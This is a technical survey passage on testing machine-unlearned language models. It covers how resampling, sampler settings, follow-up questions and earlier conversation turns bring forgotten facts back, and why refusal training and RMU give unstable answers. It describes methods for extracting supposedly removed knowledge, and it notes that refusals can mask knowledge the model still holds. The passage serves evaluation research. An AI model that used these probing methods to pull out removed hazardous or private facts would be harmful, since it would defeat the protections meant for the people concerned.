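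| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.480 | 0.602 | 0.141 |

Leakage rises steeply with $k$ for every method in the table. LoUK seems nearly successful on a single sample, with leakage of about 5%, but by 128 samples it leaks the answer to about 60% of questions. It also falls behind BLUR-NPO between 64 and 128 samples, so the choice between the two depends on how many attempts the developer expects. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that rankings mostly stay the same as $k$ grows, which is true of the other methods here but not of these two. Absolute scores also need careful interpretation, since the retrained model, which never saw the facts, reached 0.622.

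The last column comes from a formula that Reisizadeh and colleagues use to summarise each curve. With $L_k$ for leak@k, they fit

$$L_k=1-(1-L_1)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

$L_1$ is the leakage in the first sample, and $\gamma$ describes how quickly further samples add to it. Each doubling of the number of samples $k$ multiplies the part still hidden by $2^{-\gamma}$. For NPO that factor is about 0.86, so each doubling exposes about 14% of what was still hidden. A good method should have low $L_1$ and low $\gamma$. A power of $k$ is more natural for a mixture of leaky and nearly safe questions than for questions that all leak at the same rate, in which case the hidden part would shrink exponentially, much faster than any power of $k$.

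The formula fits most of the curves well. For NPO, it predicts 0.73 at $k=128$, close to the measured 0.745. The fit is worse for LoUK, where the formula predicts 0.29 at $k=8$ and 0.52 at $k=128$, but the measured values are 0.204 and 0.602. LoUK's leakage starts below the fitted curve but is above it by $k=128$, so $\gamma$ understates the risk when many samples are drawn.

Sampling noise has little effect on the totals. Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated one evaluation 25 times with new random seeds, and the standard deviation was 0.0011 at $k=1$ and 0.0066 at $k=128$. (They label that model RULE, their own remedy, but its scores match those of plain gradient difference.) Systematic errors by the entailment model are more concerning, because leak@k depends on the worst answer. With 200 answers and $k=128$, one answer wrongly marked as a leak raises the estimate for that question from zero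 to 0.64.

The MUSE test used Llama-2-7B and 100 questions about BBC news articles. The correct answers are short key phrases, and replies were scored by how much of the phrase they contained. NPO's score rose from 0.23 at $k=1$ to 0.94 at $k=128$, close to the 0.97 of the model before unlearning. BLUR-NPO's score rose from 0.12 to 0.79. Asked how many jobs Vodafone planned to cut, both models gave an irrelevant reply when sampled once but produced the correct figure of 11,000 at least once in 128 samples.

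In a follow-up, *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) compared RMU, the only feature-randomisation method in these trials, with other methods on the same TOFU forget set. RMU lowered the standard entailment score from 26.7% to 17.4%, slightly better than NPO's 18.6%. With 64 samples, however, it leaked on 96.7% of questions, compared with 84.3% for the original model and 75.9% for NPO. RMU had done fairly well when Yu and colleagues tested it on reworded TOFU questions, so a model's resistance to rewording is a poor guide to its behaviour under resampling.

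It is strange that a model unlearned with RMU leaks more than the original model. RMU may spread probability over many more answers, making the right one more likely to appear in 64 attempts. The entailment model may also misclassify some of the odd text that RMU produces. Either way, 96.7% does not measure how much knowledge remains. The follow-up's figure for NPO is also almost seven points above the 69.2% in the earlier paper, although both papers used the same base model and forget set, so small differences between methods are not very meaningful.

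Reisizadeh and colleagues tested RMU and NPO on WMDP's biology questions, using the open model Zephyr-7B. RMU's multiple-choice score rose with the number of samples $k$, but multiple choice is a poor fit for this measure because someone picking a random letter each time would be right at least once in eight attempts on 90% of questions. The researchers therefore also had the model answer in its own words and used another language model to grade the replies. RMU's leakage again rose with $k$ when sampling was very random, but there was almost no leakage when sampling was less random.

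NPO's scores on WMDP did not rise. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 26%, close to chance, and its written replies were largely gibberish. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, an apology for not knowing, the NPO model chose it 94.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for RMU and 12.4% for the original model. Stable behaviour under sampling can therefore mean that a model has stopped producing usable answers on the subject.

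None of these trials included refusal training. The leak@k of a model trained to refuse would depend on how much probability remains for replies other than a refusal, which the rejection rate under greedy decoding does not measure.

### Temperature and the top-p cut-off

The sampler's settings strongly affected leakage. Reisizadeh and colleagues varied the temperature and the top-$p$ cut-off between 0.2 and 1, and found that the cut-off mattered more. On TOFU with $p=0.2$, leakage hardly grew with the number of samples, even at a temperature of 1. Without a cut-off ($p=1$), it grew even at a temperature of 0.2.

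Top-$p$ sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds $p$. At $p=0.2$, if the most probable token has a probability above 20%, it is the only one kept, so most steps become greedy. Drawing 128 answers at this setting mostly repeats the greedy test 128 times. For example, Reisizadeh and colleagues asked for the name of an invented author born in Tel Aviv, where the correct answer was Moshe Ben-David. At a temperature of 0.2, the NPO model's most revealing answer was "Amos Golan" with $p=0.2$, but it gave the correct name with $p=1$.

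On MUSE, raising either setting increased leakage, although the cut-off still had the larger effect. Answers to retain-set questions stayed about as good throughout, so the leaks did not come from settings extreme enough to break the model. A company that runs its own chatbot could avoid many of these leaks by choosing a strict cut-off, but this would not help with questions whose greedy answer already leaks. Anyone who downloads an open model can choose other settings.

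### How one token can lead to the whole answer

Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that an answer of several tokens often isn't safe even if its first token is improbable, because the model predicts each new token from the ones it has already produced. Once sampling happens to pick the first sensitive token, the rest of the answer can become likely.

Their example is a MUSE question about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. They drew 500 answers from an unlearned model and examined those that gave the price. In these answers, the model gave the digit 4 an average probability of 18% after the pound sign, and the final zero 86% after "£45.5". Greedy decoding would never produce the price if another digit was more likely after the pound sign, but sampling could still select the 4, after which the rest of the price became increasingly likely.

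The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so unlearning that suppresses every token makes the answer much rarer than unlearning that suppresses only the first. Suppose an answer has five tokens. If the first has a probability of 2% and each of the others 90%, the whole answer will appear about 1.3% of the time, and a set of 64 samples will include it more often than not. If each of the five tokens had a probability of 2%, the answer would appear about three times in a billion.

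The general mechanism is plausible, but the driving-test figures support this account only weakly because they are averages over just two leaking answers. The final zero is also easy to guess, since prices in pounds normally have two decimal places and often end in 50 pence. Comparing the model with a retrained one given the same opening digits would show how much of the rising confidence comes from memory.

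### Leakage per answer or over many answers

A year before leak@k, Scholten and colleagues proposed testing unlearned models by sampling. They wanted a guarantee about the next answer a user might receive. For a yes/no score, they counted the leaks among $n$ samples and calculated an upper limit on $p$, the chance that the next answer leaks. They used the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, with 99% confidence.

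They applied it to a public version of Llama-2 that had been trained to unlearn the Harry Potter books. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the question's keyword. Greedy decoding suggested that the unlearning had worked, but for 38% of the questions the upper limit was above 10%. With 1,024 samples, a limit that high requires about 80 leaking answers, so statistical caution alone can't explain it. Some keywords may have appeared by chance, though, and there was no retrained model for measuring how often that happens.

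For graded scores such as overlap, Scholten and colleagues bound the chance that an answer reveals more than a chosen amount. Because the bound assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, it can never fall below 4.7% with 1,024 samples, even if no answer exceeds that amount. For routine use during development, they offer a simpler score without a guarantee, the mean leakage plus twice its standard deviation. On TOFU, the mean for gradient ascent and gradient difference was about the same as the greedy score, but the standard deviation was considerable, which the mean alone would not have shown.

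Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this approach averages the leakage measured in each answer, so it does not show how the risk grows when someone keeps asking. They also criticise its use of word overlap on TOFU, and the Carmen Montenegro example illustrates why.

The criticism of overlap is sound, but the disagreement over repeated asking is smaller than it looks. For a single question with a yes/no score, $p$ determines leak@k, so a limit on one gives a limit on the other. If none of 1,024 answers leaks, the 99% upper limit on $p$ is about 0.45%, which limits leak@64 to 25%. Information is lost only when a tester averages over questions before considering repeated attempts, as in the example with rates of 4% and 0%. The Harry Potter test avoids this by giving a separate limit for each question.

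Unlike leak@k, the bounds also account for leaks that the sample may have missed. If 200 answers to a question are all clean, the leak@k estimate for that question is zero, but at 99% confidence the leak rate could still be as high as 2.3% per answer, which would mean a 77% chance of a leak in 64 attempts. This matters more for a claim about one person's private details than for an average over 400 questions. Someone who has asked a company to remove a particular fact would want the bound for that fact, while leak@k would be more useful to a researcher comparing methods.

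The appropriate number of attempts also depends on how the model is used. One curious user may ask a question two or three times, but a popular chatbot may receive it from thousands of people, and a determined user can automate the process. Per-answer leakage predicts how many of those replies will contain the fact, while leak@k predicts whether any of them will. Leak@k is more relevant when a single disclosure is enough to cause harm.

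### Diffusion language models

All the models above generate text from left to right. Masked diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, called denoising steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. They have no fixed first token, so the explanation that one sensitive token leads to the next does not apply to them unchanged.

Unlearning results in diffusion language models also vary strongly with the generation settings, according to *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Diffusion Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026). Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, identify these settings as the output length and the number of denoising steps. A tester who keeps both settings fixed could therefore miss leaks, even after sampling the model many times.

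## Does a model that says it does not know keep saying so?

Resampling starts a new conversation each time, but a user who gets "I don't know" from a chatbot may well ask again in the same one. In a paper published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Gu and colleagues tested whether unlearned models keep refusing when this happens.

### What counts as honest unlearning

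Earlier work on language models divides honesty into two parts. Self-knowledge means that a model says it doesn't know when it can't answer a question. Self-expression means that it reliably states what it does know, however the question is phrased. Gu and colleagues apply both to unlearning. On the retain set, an honestly unlearned model must stay as useful and honest as it was before unlearning. On the forget set, it must have lost the knowledge, say so when asked, and keep saying so when the user rewords the question or mildly challenges the reply.

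Suppose a model is meant to forget that Stephen King was born in 1947. It fails if it answers "1947" or invents another year. If it answers "I don't know", it passes only if it doesn't give a year when the user asks again. The definition covers only factual and high-risk questions, since varied answers to a creative request are harmless.

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) sets a similar goal, "honest ignorance", for models that also accept images. It warns that if a test only checks whether the right answer has disappeared, a model can score well by inventing answers, or by refusing to answer while still retaining the knowledge.

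### The models

Gu and colleagues compared nine methods from three families on WMDP's biology questions, using the open model Zephyr-7B for their main results. IDK+AP was the refusal-training method. The feature-randomisation methods were RMU, ME+GD and a version of RMU called BLUR, which uses the same idea as BLUR-NPO. The other five were gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, and variants of the first two that use sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that makes a trained model less sensitive to small changes in its parameters.

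They also combined two families by giving refusal training to a model that had already undergone RMU. This is useful because RMU removes most of the model's ability to answer the questions, so its refusals should be easier to maintain than those of a model that can still answer them.

### Refusing once and refusing twice

The rejection rate (RR) is the share of forget-set questions on which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Gu and colleagues measured it on about 1,200 questions that the model had to answer in its own words, with and without an instruction to refuse when unsure. A low rate identifies models that have lost the facts but make up answers instead of saying they do not know.

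They then followed up every refusal by asking whether the model was really sure it didn't know. A "Yes" or a fresh refusal counts as standing by the first reply. The share of refusals that survive is called QAMRC, for Q&A Multi-turn Rejection Consistency. Multiplying it by the rejection rate gives RR2R, the rejection rate after two rounds:

$$\text{QAMRC}=\frac{N_{\text{both}}}{N_{\text{first}}},\qquad \text{RR2R}=\text{RR}\times\text{QAMRC}=\frac{N_{\text{both}}}{N}$$

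Here $N$ is the number of questions, $N_{\text{first}}$ the number refused in the first round and $N_{\text{both}}$ the number refused in both. QAMRC detects refusals that the model abandons under a mild challenge. RR2R also penalises a model that rarely refuses, even if it maintains its refusals when challenged.

The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B, with QAMRC worked out from the other two columns.

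| Model | RR | RR2R | QAMRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% | 76% |
| ME+GD | 3.58% | 3.10% | 87% |
| RMU + refusal training | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |

Feature randomisation alone produces few admissions of ignorance, as expected from a loss that doesn't specify what the model should say. Adding refusal training to RMU raises the rejection rate to 63.41%, or about 760 of 1,200 questions, but the model still refuses after the follow-up in only about 314 of those cases.

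IDK+AP without RMU also refused relatively often, and many of its refusals lasted two rounds. But it still did well on multiple-choice questions about the material, so Gu and colleagues describe its refusals as masked knowledge. They treat a high QAMRC as necessary but not sufficient for honest unlearning. They also stress that QAMRC reflects what a typical user would see, not how well a model resists a determined attacker.

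### How much weight the refusal scores can bear

RMU's drop from 1.36% to 0.19% has the least evidence behind it of these results. If the percentages are out of the 1,200 questions, RMU refused about 16 times at first, and two of those refusals persisted. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for two out of 16 runs from about 2% to 38%, so RMU's refusals may persist almost as often as those of the model with added refusal training. These results support the conclusion that RMU hardly ever refuses, but they show very little about how often its refusals persist.

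Some of those 16 may not be refusals. Gu and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I don't know" and single words such as "sorry", "unknown" and "unclear". The reply "Her birthplace is unclear, but she grew up in Taipei" would therefore count as a refusal. They tested this search on 4,000 replies from four unlearning methods, using the language model GPT-4.1-mini to judge which were refusals. The search found 90.6% of the refusals, and 87.6% of the replies it flagged were refusals. It also flagged 2.3% of the replies that were not refusals.

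At an error rate of 2.3%, the detector would wrongly flag about 28 of 1,200 ordinary answers as refusals, which is more than the totals for RMU (16) or the original model (22). The 87.6% precision is also too high for these two models, because they refuse less often than the models in the check, where the published error rates imply that about 15% of replies were real refusals. When refusals are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what the detector flags. The problem is much smaller for RMU with refusal training, which refuses most of the questions.

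A model that always replies "Yes" to the follow-up question gets a perfect QAMRC, whatever it knows. It is also unclear how "No" is scored. Gu and colleagues class it as abandoning the refusal, but their detector, which they also run on the second replies, counts a bare "No." as a refusal. By their formula, a model could retract its claim of ignorance and still score as consistent.

The question also assumes that the model has claimed not to know, but some of the refusal phrases that Gu and colleagues prepared for IDK+AP are refusals to discuss the subject. Someone who says "I can't talk about that" and then admits they are not sure that they don't know the answer has not contradicted themselves. If the model learned such phrases, this mismatch could explain part of the fall from 63.41% to 26.17%.

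Two other scores suggest that the fall has more to do with the refusals themselves than with a general habit of saying "No" or giving in to pressure. In one test, the model answered common-sense questions and then judged, with "Yes" or "No", whether its own answers were reasonable. RMU with refusal training said "Yes" 83% of the time, slightly less often than the original model (88%). In the other test, the prompt gave worked examples whose correct option was always A, then questions with a different correct option. RMU with refusal training scored 67.47 for resisting this false pattern, compared with 53.37 for the original model.

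The follow-up allows only a "Yes" or "No", so even a model that genuinely takes back its claim not to know reveals nothing about the forgotten subject. The 37-point drop between the two rounds is a loss of refusals, and a third question asking for the answer itself would be needed to find out how many of those lost refusals lead to leakage.

### "I don't know" as an answer option

Multiple-choice questions can be used to test this without a refusal detector. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, E, which said "I don't know", and recorded how often the model chose it, which they call the Choose-IDK Rate (CIR). They then replaced the text of E with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California", and again recorded how often the model chose it, which gives the Choose Other Rate (COR). A model that picks E because it recognises that it does not know the answer should have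 a high CIR and a low COR.

Gradient-ascent models had a very high CIR, but their COR was similarly high. They were avoiding the first four options or favouring the last, regardless of its content. This casts doubt on a result from Reisizadeh and colleagues, who tested an NPO model on the same biology questions and found that it chose an apology for not knowing 94.2% of the time. Without an irrelevant sentence for comparison, that figure doesn't show that the model was admitting ignorance.

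As a further control, Gu and colleagues moved the special option to a random position among the five. A model that always picks E, or one that guesses at random, would then choose the special option about 20% of the time.

| Model | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| RMU | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| IDK+AP | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| Gradient difference | 19.7% | 17.9% |
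| NPO | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| SimNPO | 20.8% | 19.9% |

Only the original model clearly distinguished the two sentences. RMU's gap of 2.8 points is less than twice the sampling error if the test used about 1,200 questions, and the gaps for NPO and gradient difference are even smaller. An RMU model that answers a biology question with a remark about the weather 15.5% of the time is close to guessing blindly.

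Position also matters for models that have not undergone unlearning. With the special option fixed at E, the original model chose "I don't know" 3.3% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 3.1%, which hid a preference that appeared when the options were shuffled. Shuffling also about doubled RMU's CIR, from 8.79% to 18.32%. These rates can therefore be compared reliably between methods only when the options are shuffled.

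The result for IDK+AP is odd because the model was trained to refuse. It does fit Ye and colleagues' finding that refusal training on written answers barely carries over to multiple choice. But the model had also become bad at following instructions. It followed them on only 26.6% of common-sense questions, compared with 99% for the original model and 98.4% for RMU, so its multiple-choice answers are less informative than theirs.

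### Changing the format and asking for a second opinion

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of "I don't know" depends on how the prompt looks. They changed the line breaks, put a word in capitals, or labelled the options with lower-case letters or the names of Greek letters. They recorded how often each model picked the "I don't know" option in each format, and took the standard deviation of these rates across formats. The standard deviation was 1.12 percentage points for the original model, 5.51 for BLUR, 7.04 for ME+GD, 12.13 for RMU and 22.67 for RMU with refusal training.

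This measure has a serious flaw because it can count following an instruction as inconsistency. The paper says it uses six formats but lists seven, and one of them tells the model to choose E if it doesn't know the answer or isn't confident. If the rate were the same in six formats and higher by $d$ in the seventh, the standard deviation would be $d\sqrt{6}/7$, or about $0.35d$. An increase of about 35 points in that one format would be enough to produce RMU's 12.13, and an increase of about 65 points would produce the 22.67. Checking whether this happened would require the rate for each format.

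The original model almost never chose "I don't know", so its total also had less room to vary. The measure compares only totals, so it would show no change if a model chose "I don't know" for different questions in each format but equally often overall. The ranking of methods may well be right, but these numbers don't show that RMU's answers are ten times as sensitive to superficial changes.

Another measure, second-asking consistency (MCQSC), is the share of multiple-choice answers that stay the same when the model is given the question again. The second prompt attributes the earlier answer to "someone" and invites the model to disagree. The test falls between a reformulation and a follow-up, because the model is shown its earlier answer but not told who gave it. The original Zephyr kept 86.5% of its answers. Versions of ReVa, a remedy that Gu and colleagues built on RMU, kept between 35%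 and 55%.

A model that picks randomly from five options would keep about 20% of its "don't know" answers, and one that always picks E would keep them all. High consistency is therefore good only if the model still works, and several of the gradient-ascent models did not. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the original model got 1,591 right, RMU 1,597, and RMU with refusal training 1,512. Gradient difference, NPO and the two variants with sharpness-aware minimisation each got 53. These identical scores probably reflect a floor in the scoring rather than 53 facts that all four models kept.

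In an earlier version of the paper, Gu and colleagues judged RMU the closest of eight methods to honest unlearning. In the later results, BLUR refuses more often than RMU, its refusals hold up better, and it is more stable across formats. But BLUR still refuses fewer than one question in eleven, so neither method comes close to meeting the definition of honest unlearning.

### Asking the model to reconsider

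Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, also tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions, along with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They evaluated gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, but not refusal training. The test took the most probable of four answer letters, so a model could neither refuse nor change its answer by chance. These experiments therefore show how stable answers are under follow-up questions, but not whether a refusal lasts.

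After the model's first answer, Pan and Wang tried three kinds of follow-up. In the first, they asked the model to reconsider without hinting whether it had been right. In the second, used only when the answer was wrong, they told the model so and asked for the correct letter. The third was the same as the second, except that they removed the first answer from the options, so the model had to choose among the remaining three.

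| Model | Right at first | Right after reconsidering | Changed on reconsidering | Right with first answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 66.93% | 65.51% | 31.26% | 48.93% |
| Llama, NPO | 24.90% | 47.76% | 26.00% | 60.25% |
| Llama, RMU | 26.87% | 26.79% | 9.90% | 36.84% |
| Zephyr, original | 62.84% | 55.30% | 35.43% | 51.37% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 24.67% | 25.06% | 1.18% | 59.12% |
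| Zephyr, RMU | 32.05% | 29.22% | 37.78% | 34.91% |

The last column counts only questions that the model first got wrong, so guessing would give 33%.

Both original models changed about a third of their answers when asked to reconsider, so a changed answer is not in itself a sign of unlearning. The RMU version of Zephyr changed 37.78%, barely more than the original. The wording of the request also matters a great deal. In Gu and colleagues' second-asking test, the original Zephyr changed only 13.5% of its answers on the same subject, although that test had five options.

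When neutrally asked to think again, Llama with NPO changed 26% of its answers and gained almost 23 points in accuracy, so at least 88% of the changes were from wrong to right. Zephyr with RMU changed more answers and lost almost three points. The request thus brought out correct answers from the NPO model, while the RMU model swapped one guess for another. Pan and Wang's description of RMU as relatively stable holds for its accuracy, but Zephyr with RMU changed its answers more often than any other unlearned model they tested.

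RMU also made the models much less likely to change an answer when told it was wrong. The original models did so at least 97% of the time, while the RMU models changed only 17.62% of wrong answers on Llama and 33.18% on Zephyr. Zephyr with RMU was about as likely to change its answer after a neutral request as after being told it was wrong. Pan and Wang call this behavioural rigidity and caution that it can look like successful forgetting.

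The NPO models showed the clearest sign of recovery when their first answer was removed. Around 60% of their second choices were right, well above the 33% expected from guessing, while the RMU models stayed close to 33%. The NPO models also beat the original models, but this comparison is unfair because the original models got only the harder questions wrong at first, whereas the NPO models got three-quarters of all questions wrong, including many easy ones.

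Pan and Wang also report total accuracy after a correction, which often reaches about 70%. This overstates the effect of the correction, because the total includes the quarter of questions that the model got right at first. Someone who guessed at random, and guessed again among the remaining options when told they were wrong, would reach 50%.

Stronger unlearning made recovery rarer. As Pan and Wang raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, accuracy in the second round fell, but the models also stopped changing their answers at all, even when told that they were wrong. Zephyr with NPO changed only 1.18% of its answers when asked to reconsider, so a tester who asked only "Are you sure?" would have found it almost perfectly consistent. But it changed 59% of its wrong answers when told that they were wrong, and it picked the right option 59% of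 the time once its first choice was unavailable.

### Earlier questions in the same conversation

Earlier conversation can also affect how a model answers a new question. Pan and Wang had each model answer five questions, told it after each one whether it was right, and gave it the correct answer if it was wrong. They then asked a new question and scored only that reply. The table shows accuracy without earlier conversation and after five multiple-choice questions on the forget-set subject.

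| Model | Biology, no history | Biology, after five questions | General knowledge, no history | General knowledge, after five questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 67.32% | 73.92% | 57.36% | 61.69% |
| Llama, NPO | 25.29% | 31.26% | 27.70% | 32.39% |
| Llama, RMU | 27.18% | 24.67% | 55.22% | 22.95% |
| Zephyr, original | 62.45% | 66.22% | 55.24% | 55.80% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 24.67% | 24.98% | 23.00% | 23.98% |
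| Zephyr, RMU | 30.95% | 25.29% | 54.28% | 25.32% |

The return of forgotten knowledge in conversation, which Pan and Wang emphasise, is modest here. Llama with NPO gained six points on the biology questions, while the original model gained almost seven, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format, which helps any model. Five multiple-choice questions about sociology helped the Llama NPO model just as much (31.81%), which supports this reading. The largest gain on Zephyr was ten points, from 24.98% to 35.04%, for NPO with a retain loss.

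The RMU models changed far more, in the opposite direction. Five questions on the forgotten subject lowered their accuracy on general knowledge from about 55% to chance. The length of the conversation did not cause the drop, since accuracy after five sociology questions was 60.85% on Llama and 55.40% on Zephyr. Llama with RMU scored exactly 22.95% whether the five biology questions were multiple-choice or open-ended, as it would if it chose the same letter every time. A user who mentioned the forgotten subject and then asked about something harmless could find the chatbot useless until they started a new conversation. Standard benchmarks don't detect this problem because they present each question on its own.

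The closest evidence on how earlier turns affect refusals comes from an ordinary model. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in conversations of one to nine turns that always ended with the same question. The model's ability to decline appropriately held steady or improved slightly when all the earlier questions were unanswerable, but got worse when some or all of them were answerable. If refusal-trained models behave the same way, a chatbot that correctly answers several questions about other novelists may be less likely to refuse the next one, about the novelist it was meant to forget. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Pan and Wang tested that sequence, although it is a natural way for a conversation to go.

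## Why do refusal training and feature randomisation give unstable answers?

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse certain questions but does little to remove the facts needed to answer them. If a reworded question doesn't trigger the refusal, the model can still give the true answer. Feature randomisation disrupts how the model processes forget-set text, leaving it without a strong preference for any answer. A small change in the prompt or randomness in sampling can then change the answer.

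### Refusal as a narrow learned response

Suppose a model normally answers "When was Stephen King born?" with "Stephen King was born in 1947", and a developer trains it to reply "I don't know". The training raises the probability of "I" as the first token. Its effect on the true answer is easiest to follow in the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. If token $v$ has logit $z_v$, its probability is

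$$p_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

For a refusal whose first token is $r$, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_r)}{\partial z_v}=\begin{cases}p_r-1 & \text{if } v=r\\ p_v & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Gradient descent raises the refusal's logit and lowers every other logit at a rate proportional to that token's probability. The logit for "Stephen" falls fastest at first because "Stephen" is the most likely token. As its probability approaches that of the next most likely answer, the two logits fall at almost the same rate, so "Stephen" never drops below the other answer. All the logits stop moving as $p_r$ approaches one. If each logit could move freely, the true answer would end up in second place, behind the refusal. In a real model the logits depend on shared parameters, so training may change this order, but changing the order doesn't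 in itself reduce the loss.

The loss also covers only the tokens of the refusal. The model learns to continue "I" with "don't" and "know", but no training example makes "1947" less likely after "Stephen King was born in". That would explain why Yu and colleagues measured only a small fall on TOFU, from 0.95 to 0.79. TOFU's usual measure is the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If the first token of a 20-token answer fell from 95% to 1% and the others stayed at 95%, the mean would still be 0.76. A drop of that size could therefore come almost entirely from the first token, and resampling can easily get past protection limited to one token.

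A paraphrase such as "What is Stephen King's year of birth?" may or may not trigger the refusal. The training examples show which questions to refuse but not what those questions have in common. A model could fit them equally well by reacting to King's name, to the words "When was", or to the layout of a short-answer question. Ye and colleagues saw refusal-trained models decline questions about other people too, so layout evidently plays some part. Gu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the training mostly linked certain word patterns to the phrase "I don't know", and that models often failed to refuse reworded questions. They give no figures for those experiments.

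*Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal systems that leave the model's parameters unchanged. A separate detector scores each question, and the system intervenes if the score reaches a threshold. Refusal training in effect builds a rough detector of this kind into the model itself. A paraphrase that scores just below the threshold gets an ordinary answer, even if it means almost the same as a question the model refuses.

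In a multiple-choice version, the model must answer with a letter, say B for 1947. According to research that Ye and colleagues draw on, a language model recalls facts about a person by gathering information at the last token of the name, after which its feed-forward layers add facts about that person. The name appears in every version of the question, so this recall can happen in any format. The model can then match the recalled year to option B, a letter that refusal training never taught it to avoid.

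Gu and colleagues tested refusal training on the WMDP biology questions, using a model labelled Llama-3-8B in their results table but Qwen3-8B in their text. After training with IDK+AP, its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 71.09% to 70.70%, a difference of about five questions in 1,200. When they added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the original model chose it 12.14% of the time and the trained model 9.77%, so whatever the model had learned about writing "I don't know" did not carry over to choosing the letter for that answer.

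This evidence is weaker than it looks. The model declined only 15.01% of open questions, so the training may have been too light to affect any format. Ye and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because their refusal training more than halved the probability of correct answers to direct questions but hardly changed the multiple-choice results.

The training method Gu and colleagues used, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), also favours a narrow change. It freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of additional ones, which only have to override the frozen parameters on questions like those in the training data. Follow-up questions are also outside that data, because each example is a single question paired with a refusal. The model therefore gets no practice in replying to a user who asks whether it is sure.

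Research on ordinary chat models suggests how a refusal could appear or disappear while the model's knowledge of the fact stays the same. Arditi and colleagues (2024) state their main finding in their title, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the activations at one layer. If $d$ is a direction of length one, $h\cdot d$ measures how strongly the pattern is present in the activations $h$. If refusal depends mainly on this quantity, fine-tuning can raise it for forget-set questions without changing how the model recalls a birth year. Rewording a question in a way that lowers the quantity again would then bring the answer back.

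Xinpeng Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Even if languages share a direction, a translated question may not activate it. Gu and colleagues name both papers as inspirations for their remedy. Both papers concern refusals of harmful requests, so it is uncertain whether a model trained to say "I don't know" about a novelist relies on the same direction.

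### How randomised activations lower confidence

In their 2024 paper on RMU, Dang and colleagues follow a randomised activation through the rest of the model to see what it does to the answer. They assume that unlearning has worked so well that, at the chosen layer $l$, every token of forget-set text has the activation

$$h^{(l)}(x)=c\,u+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\eta I)$$

Here $c\,u$ is RMU's fixed target, and $\varepsilon$ is a small error with variance $\eta$ that differs from one input to the next. Let $g$ stand for all the later layers and $W$ for the matrix that turns the final activations into logits. Because the error is small, a straight-line approximation gives

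$$z\approx W\big(g(c\,u)+\nabla g(c\,u)^{\top}\varepsilon\big)$$

The logits therefore follow a normal distribution. Their mean is $W g(c\,u)$, and their variance depends on $\eta$ and on how steeply the later layers' output changes around $c\,u$.

Neither $c$ nor $u$ depends on the question, so the mean is the same for every forget-set question and only the error varies. Two wordings of one question can therefore produce different logits for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The error is the same whenever the prompt is identical, so variation in the error explains why answers change when a question is reworded, but not why they change when the same prompt is resampled.

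Dang and colleagues hypothesise that randomised activations also lower the model's confidence in whatever token it produces next, which would explain why resampling matters. They based this on earlier research, which found that neural networks tend to give lower scores to inputs unlike those in their training data. To test the hypothesis, they put 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and computer security to Zephyr-7B before and after RMU. They let each model generate 30 tokens by greedy decoding and recorded the largest logit at every step. After RMU, these logits were lower overall and clustered more tightly.

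The result is consistent with lower confidence but doesn't establish it, because the largest logit is only an indirect measure of confidence. Adding five to every logit would raise the largest one by five without changing any probability, since probabilities depend on the differences between logits. The gap between the top two logits, or the entropy of the distribution, would have tested the hypothesis more directly.

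When Dang and colleagues raised the scaling coefficient $c$ on Zephyr, forget-set activations lined up more closely with $u$, and the cosine of the angle between the two approached one. A larger $c$ thus brings Dang and colleagues' assumption closer to true. It also lowered accuracy on WMDP further, but did more damage to general knowledge.

Dang and colleagues also suggest that a larger $c$ makes the logits more random, since the variance of $c\,u$ is $c^2$ times that of $u$. They present this only as a possibility, because the later layers are too nonlinear for a complete analysis. Their reasoning also has a gap, because a developer draws $u$ once and keeps it. The variance of $c\,u$ therefore describes differences between models trained with different random targets, not how one finished model responds to different prompts.

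If the assumption were literally true, a model would process every forget-set question in the same way. It could then behave in one of two ways. If the shared mean $W g(c\,u)$ strongly favours one option, the small errors can't overturn it, and the model gives the same answer to nearly everything. If the mean favours the options almost equally, the errors determine the answer, which then changes with the wording. This could explain why, in Pan and Wang's results, Llama with RMU seldom changed its answer when asked to reconsider, while Zephyr with RMU changed more than a third of its answers.

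Entropy maximisation aims for a flat distribution directly, though how flat it becomes in practice depends on the balance with the retain loss.

### An illustration of agreement

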